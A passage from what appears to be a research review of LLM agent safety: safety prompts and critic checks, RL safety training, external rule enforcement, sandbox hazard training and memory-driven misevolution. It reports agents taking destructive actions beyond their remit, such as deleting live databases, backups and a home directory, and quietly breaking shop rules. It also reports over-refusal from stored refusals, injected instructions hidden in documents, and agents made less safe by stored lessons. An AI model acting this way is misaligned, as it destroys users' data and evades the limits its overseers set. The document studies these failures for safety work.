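The verdict an agent writes may affect its actions more than the internal judgement behind it. In one of the models, Mistral Small, the preferred action changed sharply when an intervention flipped the written verdict from one label to the other, and hardly changed when the label stayed the same. This result comes from a single model in a simulated workspace, but it is consistent with the success of remedies that show the agent a written criticism.

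### Reminders and second opinions

Tang and colleagues tried two such remedies on eight models. The simpler one was a safety prompt, a set of guidelines that the agent receives along with its task. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test from 18.3% to 55.2%. The other remedy added a separate check before each action:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A second copy of the same model rewrites the run so far as a short, abstract description.
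3. A third copy judges the proposal. If it finds a risky tool call that the user hasn't confirmed, it returns a criticism.
4. The agent proposes a new action.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 79.6% of the time with this check. The average pass rate across the eight models was 14% with no remedy, 45% with the safety prompt and 69% with the check. One round of criticism gave most of the benefit.

The abstract description helps the checker identify the important problem. In one case, an agent was about to send out financial data. The checker flagged the date range when it had no description, but when it had one, it flagged that the user had not agreed to share sensitive information.

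The results with the check also address part of the objection to the three tests. If these models simply called everything risky, the checker would have blocked useful actions too, and helpfulness would have dropped sharply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness score was 1.45 out of 3 with the check and 1.52 with the safety prompt, so the model could tell risky actions from acceptable ones reasonably well. It still failed one dangerous case in five, and Llama-3.1-70B failed more than half.

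A reminder can be accurate and prominent and still not work. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents projects of up to 15 steps or more, with rules such as doing each step only once unless told to redo it. In one run, the agent wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then ordered the same work again. For the model Qwen3-235B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, success depended on how forcefully the software passed on the state of the project:

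| What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| The rules and the conversation so far | 38% |
| An exact checklist as well | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, with forbidden actions blocked | 98% |

When the model could reason before each turn, the last two no longer differed significantly. This suggests that telling the migrating agent "this connection is live, do not reset" just before the command would work better than putting the same fact on page 40 of the manual.

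### Practice

If the trouble lies in turning knowledge into action, practice is an obvious remedy. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with a bandit problem, a standard exercise in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons that pay out different average rewards. A well-known method called UCB gives each button $a$ a value, in its usual form

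$$\bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and $t$ is the current step. The agent presses the button with the highest value. An untried button has $N_a = 0$, so it comes before all the others.

The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the values and then act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when its reasoning was correct, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, or 64% according to the paper's introduction.

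They then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the models' own reasoning and the rewards they earned. Both lost less reward to bad choices after training. The 2-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the available buttons and became less likely to repeat the most frequent recent action. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game.

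According to the abstract, the training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The evidence for this is indirect, because the gap was measured directly in the 27-billion-parameter model, while the training was done on the two smaller ones. The smaller models made better choices after training, which is consistent with a narrower gap but could also mean that they learned to reason better.

Training the smallest model to imitate 32,000 runs of the UCB method also worked, and the model did about as well as the method itself. A similar pattern appears in *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of planning for robots. Several models recognised over 91% of unsafe actions but still produced plans that broke safety rules. Adding a few worked examples of safe behaviour consistently raised the share of plans that were both successful and safe, while written guidelines mainly helped the stronger proprietary models.

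This is moderate evidence that practice or examples can teach an agent something that reading a rule does not. It is weaker evidence about hazards, because the bandit task has none and the training rewarded trying unfamiliar buttons, which would be the wrong habit if one of them deleted a database. Tang and colleagues propose training agents on large numbers of simulated risky runs, but they did not test this.

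### Violations that the score misses

Benchmarks that score mainly the final state of the database, as τ²-bench does for its shop tasks, can hide the gap between knowing a rule and following it. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) searched 1,368 shop runs by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for breaches of two rules that the score doesn't check. One requires the agent to identify the customer before using most tools, and the other forbids changing an order's address after changing its items.

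| What the agent did | Times | Runs | Runs with full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up products before identifying the customer | 32 | 17 | 13 |
| Changed the address in a later turn than the items | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Changed both in the same turn, items first | 8 | 8 | 6 |

They also found two full-score runs in which the agent changed an address without asking for confirmation. A full score was therefore no evidence that the agent had followed the shop's rules, though these breaches were rare and mostly harmless, and the audit covered only a few of the rules.

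Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore score rule-following separately from success. Their safety score is

$$1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

where $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks without a violation and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity of the violations. An agent that causes the worst possible harm in one task out of a hundred still scores 0.99. For this reason the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability average and treat it as a hard constraint.

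Scores can also understate how often agents follow rules. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found 17 loopholes in the written airline and shop policies of τ²-bench, five of which affected tasks that agents had failed. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of nine similar benchmarks, reports that a response can follow an explicit rule and still be marked wrong. Some apparent disobedience therefore comes from different interpretations of the rule.

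### Rules as checks outside the model

Software around the model can enforce a rule that the model can't be trusted to apply. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that rules can be enforced only there. It reasons that the harm in deleting a record depends on how the authority the agent uses compares with the authority the user granted, which the text the model reads doesn't show. The paper recommends giving each agent the least privilege it needs and enforcing the limits mechanically. It probably goes too far in saying that training can't produce safe action, since the GPT-6 models rarely acted unsafely in Alt's tests. But its argument applies when the agent can't see what it has permission to do.

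Palumbo and colleagues show how such enforcement can work. Their system, FORGE, takes rules in Datalog, a simple logical language, which a language model can draft from the written policy. In that notation, two rules for the migrating agent might read:

```
Deny(a) :- Reset(a), LiveDatabase(a).
Deny(a) :- Reset(a), not ConnectionChecked(a).
```

The first rule denies any reset of a live database. The second denies any reset unless the agent has already checked its connection. FORGE records each message, tool call and result, along with which earlier events could have influenced it. Before an action takes effect, FORGE checks the rules against this record. If they deny the action, FORGE blocks it and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

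On τ²-bench, three leading models had the full written policy in their prompts, yet they attempted calls that broke it in about one run in ten. This estimate assumes that the compiled rules FORGE used to check the calls were right. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs and 131 of 1,368 shop runs, and most of those runs went on to succeed. With FORGE, the chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task rose from 58.0% to 67.3% for airline tasks and from 71.9% to 74.6% for shop tasks. Each check typically took less than a millisecond.

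The guarantee covers the compiled rule, which may differ from the written one. The airline policy requires the customer to confirm each change, but the compiled version accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different booking. A language model that translates a policy can also leave out a clause or misread a condition, so people have to compare the result with the original. The check also won't cover any hazard that the document omits.

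A check also depends on complete and accurate facts. FORGE can't block an action that reaches the outside world by a route it doesn't monitor. If its records list a live database as a test copy, it will let the reset through. Some rules depend on meaning, such as whether a message reveals private information. FORGE can pass these questions to a language model, but the answer is only as reliable as that model.

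Strict rules also stop useful work. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in documents, one FORGE policy cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking helps when failures are frequent and software can detect them from the state of the task. When their gate had to interpret free text, its mistakes made a smaller model score lower than it did with no help.

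Deletions of company data show why it matters where a check is placed. Rabanser and colleagues note that the Replit agent wiped a live database "despite instructions forbidding it". In April 2026, an agent misread a routine task and deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. A rule in the prompt helps little if the agent doesn't realise that it applies, and the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in.

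An outside check could have stopped the PocketOS deletion only if the command passed through it and it could reliably detect that the target was live. Credentials that couldn't delete live data or backups would have been a simpler barrier, since they don't depend on anyone recognising the danger. They would also prevent the agent from retiring an old database when the company wants that, so a person would have to grant permission for that one job.

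## How does an agent learn hazards from its own sandbox runs?

Credentials and outside checks limit what an agent can do, but they don't make the model less likely to try a dangerous command. Sandbox training is meant to do so by letting the agent act and giving it feedback on the results. The feedback may be a numerical penalty, a reward for leaving someone else's work alone, the result of the action itself, or a warning that something was unsafe, without further detail. Most methods use this feedback to update the model's weights, though one uses it to write a list of rules into the prompt.

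### A price on danger

The usual way to train an agent on the constrained decision problem is to turn the limit on cost into a price that changes during training. This is the Lagrangian form of the problem:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - \kappa\big)\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. In each round of training, the agent makes a batch of runs and the training procedure adjusts its weights to raise the value in the large brackets. Then the procedure adjusts the price:

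$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - \kappa)\big)$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the average cost in the latest batch and $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves. The price rises while the agent is too dangerous and falls while it is safer than it needs to be.

In the invented example of the half-finished migration, a reset always finishes the job but destroys the live database in 1% of runs, while careful repair works in 90% of runs and never destroys it. The limit $\kappa$ on the average rate of destruction is 0.001. Suppose $\eta$ is 100 and the agent adapts fully to the new penalty after every round. When the penalty is 0, the agent always resets, so the average rate is 0.01 and the penalty rises by $100 \times (0.01 - 0.001) = 0.9$. After twelve rounds the penalty is 10.8. A reset is then worth $1 - 0.01 \times 10.8 = 0.892$, less than the repair's 0.9, so the agent switches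 to repair. The rate drops to 0 and the penalty falls by 0.1 a round. Once it is below 10, the agent resets for another round.

From then on, the agent resets in one round out of ten, so on average it meets the limit exactly. But within any given round it either always resets or never does, so the developer has to check the version that training ended on. Real training changes the agent more gradually, though such swings are a known problem with the method.

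To train the migrating agent this way, an engineer could build a sandbox with two made-up databases, mark one as live, and program the sandbox to return a penalty of 1 whenever the agent empties the live one. The engineer removes the penalty after training, but what the agent learned from it stays in the weights.

### Execute, refuse or verify

Work on language-model agents often uses a simpler method, in which a run earns its reward only if it also passes a safety test. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two open models of 7 and 14 billion parameters this way. They had a larger language model write 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs, and sorted them into three classes. The agent should execute benign requests, refuse malicious ones, and check with the user before acting on sensitive ones, which are innocent but could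 do damage. It should also stop and ask when a tool's output contains hidden instructions.

When the agent calls a tool, the sandbox pauses the model, runs a simulated version of the tool and returns the result. When the agent asks for confirmation, the sandbox answers yes or no at random. For a sensitive request, the reward is, in simplified notation,

$$r = f \times \mathbf{1}\big[\text{asked} \wedge \big((\text{yes} \wedge \text{acted}) \vee (\text{no} \wedge \text{did not act})\big)\big]$$

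where $f$ is 1 if the output is correctly formatted and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets is true. An agent that resets a live database without asking earns 0. It also earns 0 if it asks, hears no and resets anyway, or if it hears yes and then does nothing.

These are the results before and after training on both user requests and tool outputs:

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
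|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests, own test | 0% | 97.3% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Malicious requests, own test | 0.9% | 99.9% | 5.6% | 99.2% |
| Risky requests, public test (ASB) | 15.3% | 50.1% | 31.9% | 43.5% |
| Successful attacks through tools, public test (lower is safer) | 36.8% | 28.3% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary tool use, own test | 56.0% | 92.5% | 75.0% | 94.6% |
| Ordinary tool use, public test (BFCL) | 95.3% | 91.3% | 95.5% | 67.3% |

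The models scored almost perfectly on tests that resemble their training data and improved much less on most of the public ones. The zeros in the first row probably also reflect the test's format, since an untrained model has had no practice with the special tag for requesting confirmation. Sha and colleagues conclude that the training preserves the agent's usefulness, but the larger model lost 28 points on the public test of ordinary tool use. A prompt-based guard was no better at preserving usefulness. It raised the untrained 14B model's score on ASB to 91.5%, but the model then completed only 4.3% of the ordinary tasks in the researchers' own test.

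These agents learned a procedure. Nothing bad happens in the sandbox when an agent skips the confirmation, and a random yes or no carries no information about danger. The agent's only signal that a request is sensitive is the class the researchers assigned to it. The training is therefore closer to drilling a written policy than to discovering a hazard. Drilling is still useful because agents often fail to act on rules they know. In one example, an administrator asked the trained agent to remove temporary files in a folder called `old_cache`, and the agent noted that deletion is irreversible and asked for approval.

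### Hazards on the screen

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes the sandbox dangerous. Its agent, SCOPE, operates a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The researchers start with an ordinary, automatically scored task and add a hazard without changing the goal. For example, they replace the official website the agent needs with a lookalike. A safe agent types the official address and finishes the task there, while an unsafe one clicks or types on the fake page. Other hazards include deceptive pop-up windows, stray passwords and notes with malicious instructions.

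A detector checks for the hazard after every step, since an agent could trigger it and then restore the screen to its earlier state. The score for a run $\tau$ of $T$ steps is

$$r(\tau) = r_c(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[(s_t, a_t) \notin \mathcal{H}\big]$$

where $r_c$ is the score for completing the task and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of forbidden events. One forbidden step makes the whole product 0.

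As a training reward, this would be lenient towards rare disasters, even though it looks stricter than a penalty. In the migration example, losing the reward for a finished job is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point, but it takes a penalty of more than 10 to deter the agent from resetting. The product works well when the dangerous route triggers the hazard nearly every time, as it does on the fake website.

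SCOPE itself involved less trial and error than this score suggests. Kang and colleagues used the score to select recorded runs for the model to imitate. They kept 460 runs that recognised a hazard and still finished the task, along with 2,199 successful ordinary runs by a stronger model and 81 hand-picked refusals. Only after this did the agent practise by reinforcement learning, and then only on ordinary tasks with no danger signal. The scores below come from two public tests:

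| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary runs | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary runs and hazard runs | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusals account for nearly all of the gain in safety. Without the refusals, the hazard runs, which most resemble learning from trial, added only about six points. The hazard runs were more useful for keeping the agent helpful. Replacing them with extra refusals reduced the share of completed tasks from 49.7% to 43.2%. The safety test may understate their value, since it counts an attack as avoided if the agent refuses or fails at the task, so an agent that gives up at a pop-up scores as well as one that closes the window and carries on.

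### A simulated user who keeps editing

The clearest case of sandboxed safety training in a widely used product comes from OpenAI. Its Codex models, which write and edit software, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during a run. A model that finds an unfamiliar edit may treat it as a mistake and revert it, destroying the user's work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company trained the model alongside a simulated user that made conflicting edits and rewarded it for not reverting them, so what the model learned is stored in its weights.

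In an equivalent exercise for the migrating agent, a simulated colleague would add a table halfway through the job. The agent's plan doesn't include this table, and a reset would make the database match the plan again. The agent earns the reward only if the table is still there at the end.

OpenAI used the same training for two earlier models, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describe. To measure the effect, it built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) add a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long run and leave the user's work alone. All scores run from 0 to 1:

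| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user's work in a long clean-up | Undoes its own changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The rise from 0.66 to 0.90 is encouraging, but it's hard to say how much of it came from training with the simulated user. The models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI has not published scores for one model with and without this training. The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with a model for which OpenAI had also added a written instruction to its command-line tool for the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later disclosed that OpenAI had tested earlier models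 with additional cautionary prompting. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from documentation.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to manage without that prompting. The largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scored 0.83, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in the same comparison. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. So the training seems able to replace most, but not quite all, of the effect of the written caution.

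The long clean-up test also suggests that the lesson was narrow. GPT-5.3-Codex was good at leaving conflicting edits alone, but when it had to clean up after itself, it scored 0.08 on preserving the user's work, lower than its predecessor. The score rose to 0.53 only with GPT-5.4 Thinking, after OpenAI had trained its agents on that situation too. Real users encountered a related failure in 2026, when, The Decoder reports, GPT-5.6 deleted files in "a handful" of cases while running without sandbox protection. While trying to change a setting for a temporary directory, it wiped the user's whole home directory. No user edit conflicted with the agent's plan, so practice with conflicting edits had little bearing on this failure.

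### Learning what actions do

An agent can also learn from a sandbox that gives no reward or warning. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert demonstrations, each a series of states $s_i$ with the expert's action $a_i$. Ordinary imitation trains the model to repeat those actions, so it never sees what other actions would have led to. In the paper's method, called "early experience", the agent proposes several alternative actions $a_i^j$ at each state, runs them and records the state $s_i^j$ that each one leads to.

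The researchers tried two training objectives on these records. The first, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict the result of an action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta\big(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j\big)$$

States are text, so predicting them is the same next-word prediction that language models already do. An agent that books flights would learn, for instance, which error message follows an invalid date. The model then trains on the expert's actions as usual.

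The second objective, self-reflection, has the model compare the result of the expert's action with the result of an alternative, and write an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's choice was better. Training then teaches the model to produce both the explanation and the expert's action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta\big(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i\big)$$

In an online shop, the explanation might note that a $30 red shirt has the right colour but exceeds the customer's $20 budget.

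Both objectives beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks, for each of three small models. These are some of the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Imitation | Predicting results | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in text | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |

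In the shopping environment, training with an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation on the full set. On unfamiliar household tasks, training to predict results raised success from 63.3% to 78.1%. Models that had this training also performed better after later ordinary reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues compared training an agent on observed consequences with training it on reasoning alone. In the second case, the model wrote explanations of an expert's actions without trying any alternatives. Training on these explanations lowered success at online shopping from 47.3% to 25.0%, while training on explanations based on observed results raised it to 58.2%. The researchers think the explanations written without observations included invented facts. A model that writes its own account of why a command is dangerous could make the same kind of mistake.

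*ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two objectives to reinforcement learning itself: predicting the result of an action and working out which action caused a given change. These objectives count for less as training goes on, so the agent first learns how the environment works and then concentrates on reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success at online shopping rose from 56.8% to 67.0%. The second objective seems useful for learning hazards, because an agent that finds its database tables empty would have practice at working out which command emptied them.

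Neither project measured safety. The agent learns how the system works, but learning to predict that a reset empties the tables doesn't teach it that the loss is bad. Self-reflection comes closer to teaching a rule because it assumes the expert's action is better, so the expert's example takes the place of a danger signal. If the expert repaired the migration and never reset it, the model has to explain why, and the lost records are an obvious reason.

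Learning from sandbox runs has two further limits. The agent tries only alternatives that it would propose, so it may never find out that a command it rarely thinks of is dangerous. It also learns only from what the environment shows it. If a command empties a second database but reports only success, the agent will learn to predict the success message and not the data loss.

### One-bit warnings

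Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave agents a danger signal with almost no content. His method, EPO-Safe, leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores everything in a short set of rules in the prompt. It works in rounds:

1. The agent plans and carries out several runs under its current rules. The first set contains one line, "Navigate to the target efficiently."
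2. After each run it receives the visible reward and a list of the steps that were dangerous, with no reasons.
3. The same model looks for patterns, such as which actions came before a warning and what the runs without warnings did differently.
4. It rewrites the rules, keeping to ten at most, and the next round begins.

Gallego states the aim in terms close to the constrained decision problem:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\sigma}[R] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\sigma}\Big[\sum_t d_t\Big] = 0$$

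Here $\sigma$ is the text of the rules, $\pi_\sigma$ is the model's behaviour when it has those rules in its prompt, and $d_t$ is 1 if step $t$ triggered a warning. The limit on danger is zero. The language model's reasoning replaces the Lagrange multiplier, so nothing guarantees that the model finds the best rules.

The main tests use AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017 in which the visible reward omits something that the designer cares about. In one of them, the agent must reach a goal and a box stands in its way. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step costs 1. The direct path takes five steps and pushes the box down into a corner, where nobody can move it again. Going round to push the box sideways takes seven steps and leaves it movable. The hidden score subtracts 10 for the trapped box:

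| Path | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, box trapped | $50 - 5 = 45$ | $45 - 10 = 35$ |
| Detour, box still movable | $50 - 7 = 43$ | $43$ |

An agent that knows only the visible reward should take the direct path, which is worth two points more than the detour. The agent learns from the warning that pushing the box down was dangerous, but not why or how dangerous. After one round of three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written a rule that entering the box's square is dangerous from the north and safe from the west, and it took the detour from then on.

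Gallego reports that agents behaved safely within one or two rounds, or 5 to 15 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical number of warnings in the last round was zero in all five puzzles. A single warning for a whole run, without the step number, worked about as well in the puzzles he tried, though sometimes a round later. But results varied across the three repetitions of each experiment. In a puzzle where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor is absent, Claude's median hidden score was 25, well below the 41 that a fully safe run earns.

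He also built five office versions of the puzzles, including a database migration. The agent can alter the database's structure step by step or replace it all at once. Replacing it earns 2 extra points of visible reward but loses 10 hidden points because it destroys data. Agents with warnings learned to alter the structure and scored 46 on both measures. Agents without warnings kept replacing it and scored about 48 visible points and 37 hidden ones.

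The rule against pushing the box from the north is less general than it looks. The danger comes from the corner, and the direction matters only because of where the walls are on this map. On a map with walls to the east, an agent that followed the rule could push the box from the west and trap it there. Three runs on one map fit both "don't push from the north" and "don't push anything where you can't get it back", and the model wrote the narrower rule. The equivalent in the office version would be a rule against one command when the company is concerned about losing data.

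### False warnings and missing ones

Real monitors make mistakes, so Gallego added false warnings to safe steps. Even when half of all safe steps received a false warning, the average hidden score across the five puzzles fell by only 15%. The agents filtered out much of the noise by comparing runs, for instance by ignoring a warning unless the same action got a warning at the same position at least twice.

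The agent failed completely in two puzzles, which the average obscures. In the box puzzle, the score fell from 43 to 35 once 10% of safe steps drew false warnings. A score of 35 is what the agent earns by taking the direct path and leaving the box in the corner, though Gallego calls the result graceful degradation to a partly safe policy. In the absent-supervisor puzzle, a false-warning rate of 20% lowered the score from 41 to 17, which is the score for taking the forbidden shortcut. False warnings did no harm where the dangerous act stands out, such as stepping on a particular button, but they wiped out the lesson where the danger was subtler. Gallego did not test missed warnings, though he expects them to be worse.

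In another comparison, agents went through the same cycle of runs and reflection without real warnings. In the box puzzle, one agent wrote itself the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction," which excludes the safe detour. In a version with customer-support tickets, closing a ticket unsolved earns more visible reward than solving it. Reflecting only on reward, Gemini 3 Flash closed every ticket unsolved and got the worst possible hidden score. Reflection had turned an unsafe habit into a written rule. Other agents that store lessons from experience can also become less cautious.

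Gallego concludes that reflection on reward alone makes agents less safe, but the evidence is mixed. In a boat-racing puzzle, the agent played perfectly at first and was sailing the wrong way two rounds later, but its visible reward had also fallen, from 10 to −5. This looks more like bad reasoning than like sacrificing safety for reward. Every report to these agents also included the line "No safety warnings", even after dangerous steps, so they were falsely reassured, which is worse than hearing nothing. Reward alone was enough to teach the safe choice when the unsafe one also lowered the visible reward, as in the puzzle with a drink that makes the agent lose control.

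### Who supplies the danger signal?

If the person who builds the danger signal into a sandbox knows what is dangerous, they could perhaps write it down so the agent doesn't have to learn it by trial.

Gallego replies that supplying the signal is easier than writing the rule. A reviewer or monitor only has to answer yes or no about a step that has already happened, while whoever writes the rule must explain what makes the step dangerous and what to do instead. A reviewer might see that a push trapped the box without being able to say how the danger depends on direction.

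His own experiments don't test this claim, because a program with access to the hidden score produced the warnings. It is possible to check how long the written rule would have been, both there and in the other training methods:

| Training | What triggers the signal | The same thing as a written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gallego, button puzzle | The agent steps on the button | Never step on the button |
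| Gallego, box puzzle | The hidden score subtracts points for the box | Never push the box where you can't get it out |
| Sha and colleagues | The agent handles a sensitive request without asking | Ask before you carry out a sensitive request |
| Kang and colleagues, fake website | The agent clicks or types on the fake page | Use only the official site |
| OpenAI, conflicting edits | The agent reverts the user's changes | Never revert the user's changes |

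In every case, whoever supplied the signal could have written the rule in one line. For the button puzzle, the rule that Claude discovered just states the trigger. For the box, the written rule is shorter and more general than the discovered one. Gallego didn't test an agent that simply receives the one-line rule. He compared EPO-Safe only with versions that had neither warnings nor rules about danger. Even EPO-Safe relies on documentation for the mechanics, because he found that agents needed a good description of how the environment works. With minimal descriptions, they couldn't think of another path and the warnings taught them nothing.

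His argument is stronger when a harm is easy to detect and has many causes. Suppose the company's sandbox counts the customer records after each step and warns when any disappear. The check takes a few lines of code, and its author doesn't need to know the database tool's commands. It catches the reset, the command that deletes whatever no longer fits the code, and the planning tool that empties its scratch database. The author could easily have written "don't lose customer records", but might not have known that all three commands lose them. The agent would learn this by trial and could then add the commands to its rules, turning a rule about outcomes into a harder-to-write rule about actions.

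The same check would miss the deletion of old backups, because every customer record would still be in place. EPO-Safe prompts the model to identify how the runs without warnings differed, so an agent that freed disk space by deleting the backups might well record that as the safe way to finish the migration.

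## Can learning from experience make an agent less safe?

An agent that saves a bad lesson, such as deleting old backups whenever disk space runs short, may apply it in every later migration. A self-evolving agent stores lessons from its own past runs and retrieves them in later tasks, without changing the model's weights. These lessons usually help it finish more tasks, but they can also make it more dangerous, even when every stored run was harmless. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an early study of the problem, calls this "misevolution" and reports that it can start abruptly, after a single incident in the agent's experience.

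### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven models collect lessons from ordinary web tasks. They then gave the agents BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests for agents that control a web browser, and counted how many requests each agent carried out. The agent's output is

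$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

where $x$ is the new request, $M(x)$ is the handful of stored lessons that seem most relevant (three in these tests), and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Only $M(x)$ changes as the agent gains experience.

The researchers tried two kinds of memory. One holds a fixed set of workflows, which the agent extracts in advance from 812 tasks. The other grows during use, as the agent adds lessons from its successes and failures after each task. These are the percentages of harmful requests that five of the models carried out:

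| Model | No lessons | Fixed memory | Growing memory | Longer prompt, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 51 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 77 | 79 | 68 |

Claude's rise with the fixed memory was six requests out of 100, which on its own could be chance. But all seven models became less safe on BrowserART and on two other tests, one set in a simulated household.

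The last column is a control for prompt length, since long prompts can make models perform worse whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues removed the retrieved lessons and had GPT-4o pad the agent's instructions with extra description to match the lessons' average length. The rates stayed within three points of the originals, so the content of the lessons caused the damage.

That content was entirely about completing tasks. In one household test, a user asked the agent to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent retrieved a lesson about activating "key components such as lighting", cited it as relevant, and planned to put the lit candle in the cabinet. According to Zhao and colleagues, stored successes show an agent how to act but never when not to. Consistent with this, agents that retrieved more lessons at a time behaved less safely, although each lesson was harmless.

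The explanation doesn't cover every case. Annotators examined requests that an agent had handled safely without lessons and unsafely with them. In the household test, they attributed 18 to 39% of these changes to formatting, depending on the model. In those cases, the agent had been safe only because it failed to produce a usable plan, and the lessons showed it how to produce one. Any improvement in skill would have removed that safety.

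### Stored refusals

Real agents also receive harmful requests while they collect lessons. Zhao and colleagues added 50 such requests to the ordinary tasks and controlled what the agent stored in memory. When the agent stored only runs in which it had complied, its safety declined further. When it stored refusals, alone or mixed with compliant runs, the rate of harmful compliance rose much less.

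The agents with stored refusals also completed fewer ordinary tasks, which the researchers interpret as over-refusal. In the household test, agents with mixed memory were safer than those with only stored compliance and more useful than those with only stored refusals.

A likely reason is that an agent can easily retrieve a stored refusal, like a stored success, in the wrong situation. For example, an agent doing a database migration may have a note about refusing to reset a live database. If someone then asks it to reset a test copy, it may retrieve that note and refuse again.

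### Notes that cover too much

In these tests, the user asked for something harmful, but hazards more often turn up in innocent tasks. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation with newer models. An agent first did a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it then received a high-stakes task, such as a large payment run, where inspecting the environment would reveal a reason to check first.

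Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in under 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the kind of task. The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke this failure, so these rates don't show how often it happens in everyday use.

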